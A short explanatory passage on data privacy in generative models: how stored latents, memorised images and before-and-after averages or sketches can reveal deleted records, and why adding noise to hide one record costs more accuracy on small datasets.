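An owner may have to delete old data for privacy reasons, but stored latents or the old model can still reveal the data. The decoder can turn latents back into images, so keeping the latents is almost the same as keeping the original images. A model that has memorised its training images can reproduce them during generative replay, and the next model may then memorise them too.

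Averages hide individuals better, but not completely. Gribonval and colleagues note that adding or deleting a record changes the sum behind a sketch by exactly that record's features. For example, if the average age in a group of ten is 40 and falls to 39 after one person leaves, anyone who knows both averages can calculate that the person was 10 × 40 − 9 × 39 = 49 years old. Similarly, comparing sketches from before and after a deletion gives the deleted record's value at every frequency, which may be enough to reconstruct the record.

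The same property makes it easy to remove a person's record from a sketch on request, whereas removing the influence of one image from a network's weights is much harder. But subtracting the record requires the original or its exact features, so an owner who has deleted the raw data would have to ask the person for the record again.

Adding random noise to the averages can conceal any one person's contribution, but it reduces accuracy far more when the dataset is small. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, changing one record can move the average of ten records by 0.1, but the average of a million by only 0.000001. Hiding one painting among ten therefore requires noise as large as many of the differences the owner wants the model to learn.
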